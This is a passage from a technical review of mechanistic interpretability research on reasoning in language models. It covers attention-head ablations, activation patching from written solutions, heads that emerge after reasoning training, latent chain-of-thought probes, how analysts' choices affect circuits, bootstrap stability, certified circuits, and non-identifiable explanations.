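| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| phi-4 | 8.4% | 60.5% | 36.3% | 0.0% | 100% |

With about ten heads removed, Llama completed almost no steps correctly. As controls, the researchers removed either a random 3% of heads or random heads matched to the chosen ones layer by layer, with three random draws for each control. Both controls did much less damage than removing the chosen heads, even when compared with a single group of chosen heads a third of their size. The layer-matched control matters because the chosen heads are concentrated in particular layers, where removing any heads might have been unusually harmful.

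Three of the models could still write well-formed proofs, but almost none of the steps were correct, so the damage wasn't just a loss of format. Qwen3-4B usually lost the format as well, which makes its score of zero weak evidence about reasoning.

Removing all three groups also hurt performance on two established tests of logical reasoning, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Phi-4 scored 35% on ProntoQA, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% on ProofWriter, where guessing would give about 33%. Llama scored 33% on ProofWriter and zero on ProntoQA, where it wrote until it reached the length limit without giving an answer. Proofs in ordinary English showed the same pattern, with scores near chance on ProofWriter and near zero on ProntoQA.

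Nguyen and colleagues describe phi-4's scores as close to chance, but 35% on a true-or-false test is well below chance, so the model wasn't simply guessing. In one of their examples, the model had to decide whether "Rex is large" is true, given that Rex is a "jompus" and a list of rules about invented creatures. The intact model found the relevant rules and answered correctly. Without the heads, it went through rules 1 to 7 in numerical order, ignored the content of most of them, and invented the words "pmpus" and "lmpus". It then judged the statement "Rex is a lmpus" instead of "Rex is large". The model had lost the ability to choose a rule, but it also had trouble copying words and keeping track of the question.

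On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for one of the three decisions did about as much damage to Qwen3-8B and phi-4 as removing random heads. It did more damage to Llama and Qwen3-4B, especially when the researchers removed the rule heads. Removing all three groups lowered the scores further, but by much less than on the logic tests. The researchers suggest that removing the reading heads for all three decisions leaves fewer backups to process the prompt. They conclude that the heads are particularly important for deductive reasoning but not exclusive to it.

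Zeroing itself may cause some of the damage, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Their random controls don't fully rule this out, because zeroing the chosen heads causes a larger disturbance if those heads normally write larger vectors than the random ones. The patching results are better evidence for what the heads do, since they use values from another valid proof and test one decision at a time. But those results cover only attention heads, and an MLP could be performing part of the computation between reading a rule and choosing it.

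### Moving activations from a written solution into a direct answer

Comparing a written solution with a direct answer is harder than comparing two proofs of the same length, because the two texts don't line up token by token. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, get around this by patching from many positions into one. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B 32 short arithmetic word problems, once with a worked example that showed its reasoning and once with an example that gave only the answer. The procedure was:

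1. Save the output of every head at every token of the written solution.
2. In the direct run, go to the position just after "The answer is".
3. Replace one head's output there with its output from one token of the written solution, and measure how the prediction changes.
4. Repeat for all heads and tokens, and average the results by part of speech, such as numbers or verbs.
5. Take the best three heads for each part of speech and patch them all together.

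Patching single heads had little effect, so the main results come from the joint patches. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69, to measure how far the patched predictions were from those of the written run. They also measured the right answer's lead over its closest competitor, as a share of the gap between the written and direct runs.

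| Activations inserted into the direct run | Distance from the written run | Share of the lead restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0 |
| From the same problem | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| From a different problem | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| Random values | 0.402 | −0.003 |

In the third row, the activations came from a different problem, with different numbers and usually a different answer, yet they produced 88% of the reduction in distance and 54% of the gain in the right answer's lead. Most of the shift in predictions therefore can't come from the intermediate results of the problem being solved. Dura and colleagues think the heads carry partly reusable signals that support reasoning. Some of these signals may have more to do with format, because the two prompts differ in their worked examples as well as in how much reasoning they contain.

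The selection of heads also makes the patches look better than they would on a new problem. For each problem, the researchers picked the heads that moved its predictions closest to the written run, then tested the joint patch on that same problem, even when the activations came from another one. Heads were also selected for the random control, but with only one random vector per head. The real activations gave a choice of heads for each part of speech, which allowed more chances to find a patch that happened to work. Choosing the heads on half of the problems and testing them on the rest would be fairer.

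The intact model solved 21 of the 32 problems with written reasoning. It solved none after the heads chosen by distance were zeroed, and 12 after random heads were zeroed. Zeroing heads chosen for their response to random activations left it solving 4 or 9, depending on the measure used to choose them. Those heads were chosen without any activations from a written solution, so some of the damage from zeroing the heads chosen by distance probably comes from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

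The selected heads aren't specific to written reasoning either. The researchers also gave the model bare sums such as "14 + 312 =", and it solved 11. Zeroing the heads chosen by distance reduced this to 3, while zeroing random heads made no difference. In the written solutions, the model with zeroed heads sometimes left out "The answer is" or mixed in details from the worked example. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning in several ways and don't claim to have found a pure reasoning circuit. The method applies all its patches at one position at the end, so it can't show how one written step leads to the next.

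### Heads that appear after reasoning training

Models usually learn to write long solutions through further training, so another approach is to compare their circuits before and after it. Park and colleagues call an attention head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's. Removing these heads gave mixed results, as described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two ways and traced its circuit every 100 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate written solutions, added many heads, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most of them stayed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own correct solutions, added only a few heads at a time, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

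The method keeps a fixed number of top-scoring edges, so a small change in score can add a head to the circuit or remove it. If the cutoff is 1,000 edges, a head whose best edge moves from rank 1,001 to rank 999 counts as emergent, although it may do almost the same thing as before. Such small changes could produce some of the turnover under GRPO. The pattern also varied between models. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, GRPO brought in many more heads after step 500, spread over the early and middle layers.

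Removing other groups of heads shows how hard it is to link these heads to reasoning. Park and colleagues zeroed five to ten heads at a time in two models trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. One group came from a circuit for trivia questions. The table gives scores on two sets of competition problems, the 2025 AIME and the easier AMC.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
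|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 66.2% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| Emergent heads | 16.6% | 59.0% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| Heads only in the original model's circuit | 23.3% | 53.0% | 43.3% | 83.1% |
| Heads from the trivia circuit | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

In the smaller model, removing the trivia heads hurt performance far more than removing the emergent ones. The trivia heads may do something basic that every task needs. In the larger model, removing any one group didn't cause a large drop on either test. The emergent heads contribute to the smaller model's performance, but these results don't show that they in particular do the reasoning.

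Changing the strength of a head can also help one task and harm another. The researchers took heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school maths and halved their output in the original model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 56% to 63%. An analyst who tested only one of these benchmarks would get the wrong idea of what the heads do.

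Qwen3-8B allows a comparison without further training, because users can turn its written reasoning on or off. Turning it off cut the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 80% to 30% but increased the number of heads in the circuits. Park and colleagues interpret the extra heads as compensation for the missing written steps. Removing some of them raised the AIME score to 36.6%, two more problems out of 30, but lowered the AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%. Given many attempts at each problem, the model found more right answers with all its heads intact. If the extra heads do compensate, their benefit is clearer over many attempts than in a single one.

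### Steps written as vectors instead of words

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studies models that feed their own vectors back in instead of writing words. It uses CODI, a training method in which one model learns both to write out its reasoning, as a teacher, and to replace the words with six vectors, as a student. Training also pushes the student's internal state just before the answer to match the teacher's.

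The test problems are short chains of arithmetic in which every intermediate result is known. The first state is the first input, $s_1 = x_1$, and each later input gives

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 3, 4 and 7, the middle result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The answer is 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves 42 after subtracting 50. The main model has three layers with two heads each.

The logit lens decoded the middle result from all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. But when the experimenters corrupted the second input, patching in the clean activations at the later vectors recovered no accuracy. Patching at the marker before the first vector brought accuracy back to as much as 100%, while patching at the first vector recovered about 80% and at the second about 70%.

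Some of those later vectors can still contribute to the answer, though. The experimenters also blocked the answer position from attending to the six vectors and the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then unblocked these one at a time. Unblocking any one of the first four vectors restored most of the accuracy, even though patching the third or fourth had no effect. A likely explanation is that patching the fourth vector leaves the wrong result in the first and second, and the answer follows those. The fourth vector would then hold a usable copy of the result that normally has little influence. Patching it while blocking the earlier vectors would test this.

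The last step happens at the answer position, which gets the third input directly from the prompt and combines it with the intermediate result. With the third input corrupted, patching the six vectors restored none of the lost accuracy, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored 100% of it. So the model computes the intermediate result first, but the six extra passes don't correspond to six reasoning steps.

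With four or more steps, the experimenters could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results. This apparent shortcut is partly legitimate because an early state affects the answer only through the product of the inputs that follow it. Once that product is a multiple of 50, a model can answer correctly without the early state. Other products can still make two different states equivalent. If the next input is 10, for example, states of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, because 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 and 8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which is 31 modulo 50.

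A prime modulus prevents this. With a modulus of 53 instead of 50, the same two states lead to 31 and 28, and multiplying by any nonzero input keeps different states different. The model then needs the whole history, and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found that accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read. The same change appeared in a task without arithmetic when the study varied how many steps merged different states. An unreadable early result therefore indicates failure only when the answer still depends on it.

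## How the analyst's choices change the circuit

Whether a circuit explains a single token or a whole written proof, an analyst chose the prompts, the ablation and the cutoff that produced it. Another competent analyst could have chosen differently. For the Dallas question, the options include these:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" |
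| Sample | 100 cities | A different 100 cities |
| Corruption | Replace Dallas with Oakland | Add noise to "Dallas" |
| Ablation | Average values | Values from the corrupted prompt |
| Unit | Whole heads and MLPs | Edges between them |
| Score | EAP-IG | Exact patching |
| Measure | Logit difference | KL divergence |
| Size | The top 200 edges | The smallest circuit with 90% faithfulness |

Two options for each of the eight choices already allow 256 different analyses.

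### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the published circuit for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, varying only the test method. The researchers who found the circuit had replaced the heads outside it with their average outputs, and the correct name kept 87% of its usual lead. Cutting edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to those researchers' hypothesis. Using values from corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions.

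A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 0.5 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%.

Some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced most such extremes to prompts on which the full model has almost no preference, so the score divides by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than usual on those prompts. Reporting that gap alongside the percentage would prevent some extreme scores from being misread as large differences between circuit and model.

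The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges matters only because it carries each token's position. Zeroing the edge removes that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts. An earlier comparison had penalized discovery methods for missing this edge, even though they used replacements that made it unnecessary. When the reference circuit was defined with the same ablation the methods used, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

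### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by picking prompts at random with replacement, a procedure called the bootstrap. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them. They ran EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method, on each dataset and compared the circuits by their Jaccard overlap:

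$$J = \frac{\text{edges in both circuits}}{\text{edges in either circuit}}$$

Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. The researchers also generated new prompts and paraphrased existing ones. The table gives the average overlap on the tasks where they tried all three. In the year task, the model must name a year later than one in the prompt.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
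|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, John and Mary | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, John and Mary | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, year task | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, year task | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The published averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, but the first two include subject–verb agreement, which the researchers didn't paraphrase. GPT-2 Small has a perfect overlap of 1.00 on that task, partly because its circuit had only one edge under most settings. Without that task, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

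Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones, which is odd. The poor quality of some bootstrap circuits may partly explain this. On the John and Mary task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama 3.2 1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new prompts. Something besides sampling must differ between the two sets of circuits, and instability among circuits that match the model so poorly is weak evidence about the stability of working circuits. GPT-2 Small's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, so their overlap of 0.67 is more informative.

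Part of the instability is real variation between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces this noise tenfold, which is enough to identify a dominant edge but not to rank several edges with similar scores near the cutoff. This is consistent with their finding that, across 330 circuits for the year task, found with varying settings in GPT-2 Small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared at all, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

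A better score can reduce some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total movement by the average slope, which is misleading when the activation moves unevenly. Suppose the activation moves by 1 while the slope is 1, then by 9 while the slope is 0. The true contribution is 1, but EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. Wu and colleagues multiply each slope by the movement at that slope, which gives 1. Their circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were similarly faithful.

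Other studies report good stability without this correction. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three random seeds and different sets of prompts, and Seth and colleagues found overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds for circuits made of whole components. Analysts therefore have to measure stability for the circuit they are studying.

### Changing the wording

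Wording can change the circuit, despite the high overlap between paraphrases. When Wu and colleagues traced each prompt separately in GPT-2 Small, they found two groups of subject–verb templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. A circuit averaged over both groups could be stable because every sample contains the same mixture. Franco and colleagues also found clusters of circuits on the John and Mary task. GPT-2 Small's circuits depended on the order of the names, while those of a small Pythia model depended more on the exact wording.

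*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, that two prompting styles share 73% of one type of attention head. The results are compatible because different edges can connect the same heads. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That is a broad conclusion to draw mainly from small models on simple tasks, but it is a good reason to trace each template separately before averaging. Rewording a multi-hop question can even reverse the order in which the model reads the two relations.

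### Changing the score or the unit

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks in five models. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

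The size of the units also affected the circuits. When EAP-IG was used to select the top 10% of heads and MLPs for each prompt, typically 89% of a prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, differing by 0.7 percentage points on average. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the recurring share fell to 4%. An analyst can therefore make a circuit look more stable by choosing coarse units, but will learn less about the task.

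Boolean logic was the closest of the six tasks to a reasoning problem. Its component circuits recurred reliably across prompts. But removing them reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random components of the same number and type, so a circuit that recurs reliably isn't necessarily important to the model's accuracy.

Seth and colleagues found a similar gap between tests. Across 12 combinations of model and task, every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour when tested by patching. When they zeroed everything outside the circuit, scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2 2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the John and Mary task.

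### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven of the analyst's choices together. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. A circuit is useful for this documentation only if a second analyst with the same model and tool would file a compatible description.

The study tested GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task. It combined seven discovery methods, seven ablations, up to four kinds of corruption, four measures, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. Mahale took every option from published work and registered the plan in advance. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications, or combinations of settings. No circuit passed the threshold rule in 8,279 of them, so the other 7,561 produced a claim.

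A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads. The most common of the nine statements, given to 41% of circuits, described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, it is

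$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten analysts study one model, and five report early layers, three late layers and two middle layers. They form 45 pairs, of which 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree. The other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 69%. In Mahale's study it was 73.2%, where nine equally common statements would give about 89%. Fixing one choice at a time helped only modestly:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
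|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Changing the sample made little difference here, partly because the statements about the circuit are coarse. Most of the circuit can still be in the early layers even if many of its edges change with a new sample.

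The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a difference in size limits how much two circuits can overlap. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%. By Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, size alone limits the overlap to 4% or less in about 47% of pairs. The median is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, since circuits of similar size may still contain many of the same edges.

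A fairer test compares circuits of equal size and uses statements that omit size and name only the dominant layers. The flip rate then falls to 27.1%. That rate is low partly because all circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. For smaller circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, the rate within each size averages about 45% with the original statements.

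Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of equal size. The flip rate was 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for the random sets, so discovery does find something about the model. This advantage holds up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random sets are more consistent, but only because they spread over nearly every head and MLP and so almost always lead to the same statement.

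Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy. This counts against the possibility, raised by *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that they are different versions of one mechanism. However, the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, and a third of the pool had 10 edges. Few analysts would present such a circuit as an explanation, so the headline flip rate probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree.

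Discarding specifications also skews the results. The rule rejected 0.3% of cases when the metric was the damage from removing the circuit, but 78% when it was how well the circuit works alone. Over half of the surviving circuits came from the first metric. The study covers one small model and one task that isn't multi-step reasoning, so its percentages don't apply to the Dallas problem. A planned replication in Pythia-160M had not been run when the study appeared.

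### Resampling a reasoning step

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For gradient methods, this needn't take 100 times as much compute. EAP-IG averages its scores over prompts, so an analyst can save each prompt's scores and average different selections without running the model again. ACDC needs a complete rerun for every sample. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC's circuits also change substantially with the order in which it tests the heads within a layer, so this order is another source of variation to check.

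For a claim about one reasoning step, how often the relevant edge appears matters more than how much the whole circuits overlap. If the edge from "Dallas" to "is" appears in 95 of 100 resampled circuits while the rest of the circuit changes, the claim about that edge is reasonably well supported. It also helps to resample by bridge entity. If Texas is the bridge entity in 20 questions, leaving out all 20 together tests whether the edge handles states in general or only Texas. Resampling can't show what information the edge carries, though, because an edge for a memorised shortcut can be just as stable.

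### Reporting across specifications

Mahale proposes that analysts list every defensible setting, use one fixed rule to turn each circuit into a claim, and report the share of settings that support the most common claim. The most lenient version of this standard requires at least 80% agreement, and the GPT-2 study reached 41%.

Testing every combination of two scores, three ablations, two measures and three cutoffs takes 36 analyses for each prompt set, although extra cutoffs add little compute once the scores exist. Reporting all 36 lets readers see whether a result depends on one unusual setting.

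For a reasoning step, results from some settings shouldn't be combined into one percentage. An edge that carries only the city should matter when Oakland replaces Dallas but not when "country" replaces "state", so disagreement between those two tests is evidence about the edge's role. Pooling makes sense for settings that leave the claim unchanged, such as two reasonable cutoffs for the same prompt pairs. The claim should be specific enough that an experiment could disprove it, like the earlier prediction that a value from the country prompt makes the model answer "Washington".

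### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a mathematical guarantee against changes to the prompt set. Their method runs a discovery algorithm on 1,000 random subsets, deleting each prompt with probability $p$. It keeps only the edges that it can confidently say appear in more than a share $\tau$ of such subsets. The guarantee covers any combination of up to $r$ added, removed or replaced prompts, where

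$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1. A changed prompt drops out of 60% of the subsets and can affect only the other 40%. An edge that appeared in 95% of the subsets would still appear in at least 55%, which is a majority. With two changed prompts, both drop out only 36% of the time, so a majority is no longer certain.

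The proof covers this majority but not the stricter threshold. After one change, a certified edge could fall from 95% to 60% and drop out of a newly certified circuit, although Anani and colleagues state the guarantee as if the edge would stay in.

On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit was as accurate as EAP-IG's but used 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30%. It still had about 4,200 edges. On the year task, the share fell from 4% to 1%. In a test on an image model, storing the scores for each example kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single analysis, instead of about 1,000 times.

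Strong guarantees also require deleting most of the data. To get a guarantee against 50 changes on the year task, the researchers deleted 99% of their 100 prompts, leaving an average of one prompt per subset. This favours edges that score highly on almost any single prompt. The milder 60% deletion rate gives a guarantee against only one change, and it would still shrink a set of 42 four-hop questions, like the one behind the GPT-J results in *Layer-Order Inversion*, to about 17.

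Certification can also discard a genuine reasoning step. If two edges both carry the information "Texas" and the algorithm selects each in half of the subsets, neither is certified. An analyst studying the Dallas problem should therefore examine the edges that narrowly fail, especially pairs in which one tends to appear when the other doesn't. The guarantee covers only the choice of prompts, so a certified edge still needs to be tested with a different ablation or measure.

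## When several explanations pass the same tests

With enough prompts, an analyst can remove most of the sampling noise from a circuit, but some disagreements between explanations would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose a researcher wants to know two numbers but can measure only their sum. If the sum is 10, then 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6, and measuring the sum again won't show which pair is right. Statisticians call the two numbers non-identifiable. An explanation of a model is non-identifiable in the same sense if an incompatible explanation passes all the same tests.

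A discovery method can return the same circuit on every run and still have picked it arbitrarily from many that are equally good.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Before their work on the bootstrap, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

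- **Circuit first:** find a set of neurons and connections that computes XOR on its own, then work out which logical operation each neuron could be performing.
- **Algorithm first:** write down a candidate algorithm, then look for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, patch those neurons from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

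The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the other search. Training one network to compute up to four logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

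These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. The same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation, and some of the circuits may differ by only one unimportant connection. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them. A language task with thousands of varied prompts should rule out more circuits. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also tiny.

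### Two sequences of steps in one network

An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how two explanations can both pass. A network receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. Let $p$ be 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and let $q$ be 1 if the last two are equal. The right answer, $r$, is 1 if $p$ and $q$ are the same. Two sequences of steps always give this answer:

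- **Combining:** compute $p$, compute $q$, then compare them.
- **Direct:** compute $p$, compute $r$ from all four inputs in one step, then output $r$. Here $p$ contributes nothing to the answer.

Suppose the network has two hidden neurons that hold $p$ and $q$. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ also knows $r$, and anyone who knows $p$ and $r$ can work out $q$. An analyst can therefore describe the same two neurons as storing $p$ and $r$. Starting with both neurons at 1, the interventions go like this:

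| Explanation | Intervention | Neurons afterwards | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | Change $p$, keep $q$ | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combining | Change $q$, keep $p$ | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | Change $p$, keep $r$ | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct | Change $r$, keep $p$ | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every prediction is right, for this starting value and the others. But the explanations differ on whether $p$ is a step towards the answer.

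The combining explanation still seems better for this network. No neuron holds $r$, so to change $r$ the analyst has to compare $p$ with $q$ and adjust the second neuron to suit. The analyst's method then does the comparison instead of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a stricter standard, constructive abstraction, that excludes this because it requires a separate group of neurons for each variable, and $r$ needs both neurons. The extra requirement is needed because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains more generally, agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

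### Phantom specialisation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in language models, using induction (copying a repeated pattern) with random words. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

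The circuits looked specialised by word frequency, because those for rarer words were bigger in the four larger models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five. But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so even repeated runs on equally common words produced very different circuits.

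The researchers then tested the circuits on each other's inputs. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of the more common words right, while circuits from the two more common bands got 72% of the rarer words right. The study attributes the difference to circuit size rather than specialisation, since the bigger circuits contain most of the smaller ones' edges.

A more specific test starts with the edges that all five conditions share, adds the edges found in only one band, and measures the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the added edges came from and by 0.733 on the other bands. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. If the band-specific edges did something special for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. The study calls this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits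 differ in structure with no corresponding difference in what they do.

To check that their method could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. Circuits found on different prompts with the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, but the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on prompts for the other rule.

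Another of the study's tests is less convincing. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band, and the model gave the other prompt's answer as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band. However, they report this for the layer where the swap worked best, layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the vector may already contain the answer, so the result reveals little about the steps that produced it.

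### Why another study found the opposite

The circuits in Mahale's study, by contrast, agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa measures this kind of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of prompts by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Observed agreement of 91% would then give a kappa of 0.5. Mahale's kappa was 0.015. The two studies differ in several ways:

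| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices, including the scoring method, ablation and measure |
| Task | Copying, in five Pythia models | John and Mary, in GPT-2 Small |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% on average in the four larger models | About 51% for the smallest circuits, 95% for the largest |
| Main comparison | Performance on each other's inputs | Whether two circuits are right on the same prompts |

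Both findings can be true, because a circuit's function may survive a change in wording but not a change in the method of analysis. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contains some evidence of this. In the largest model, average accuracy fell from 88% to 2% when circuits of the same size were found with EAP-IG instead of ACDC.

A kappa near zero doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, though. Mahale's largest circuits agreed on 92% of prompts, and circuits with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would agree on about 90%. Two circuits could carry out the same steps but make their few mistakes on different prompts because each leaves out different minor parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports agreement on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, but accuracy alone could explain most of that, so it doesn't prove that the circuits share a mechanism. A better comparison would take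 accurate circuits from different methods and test whether the edges unique to each one improve the other.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even when two explanations predict different results, an intervention can support the wrong one. Patching a whole vector replaces everything it carries. To isolate one piece of information, researchers can patch along a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1:

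$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \left[(h' - h)\cdot v\right]v$$

Here $h$ is the original vector and $h'$ is the vector from the other prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$. It then ignores the first number, doubles the second and adds the third. The second number is always zero, so the output is $x$, but a nonzero value there would change the output.

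Suppose an experimenter patches the activation from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch uses a difference in the first number to activate the second, creating a route to the output that no normal run uses.

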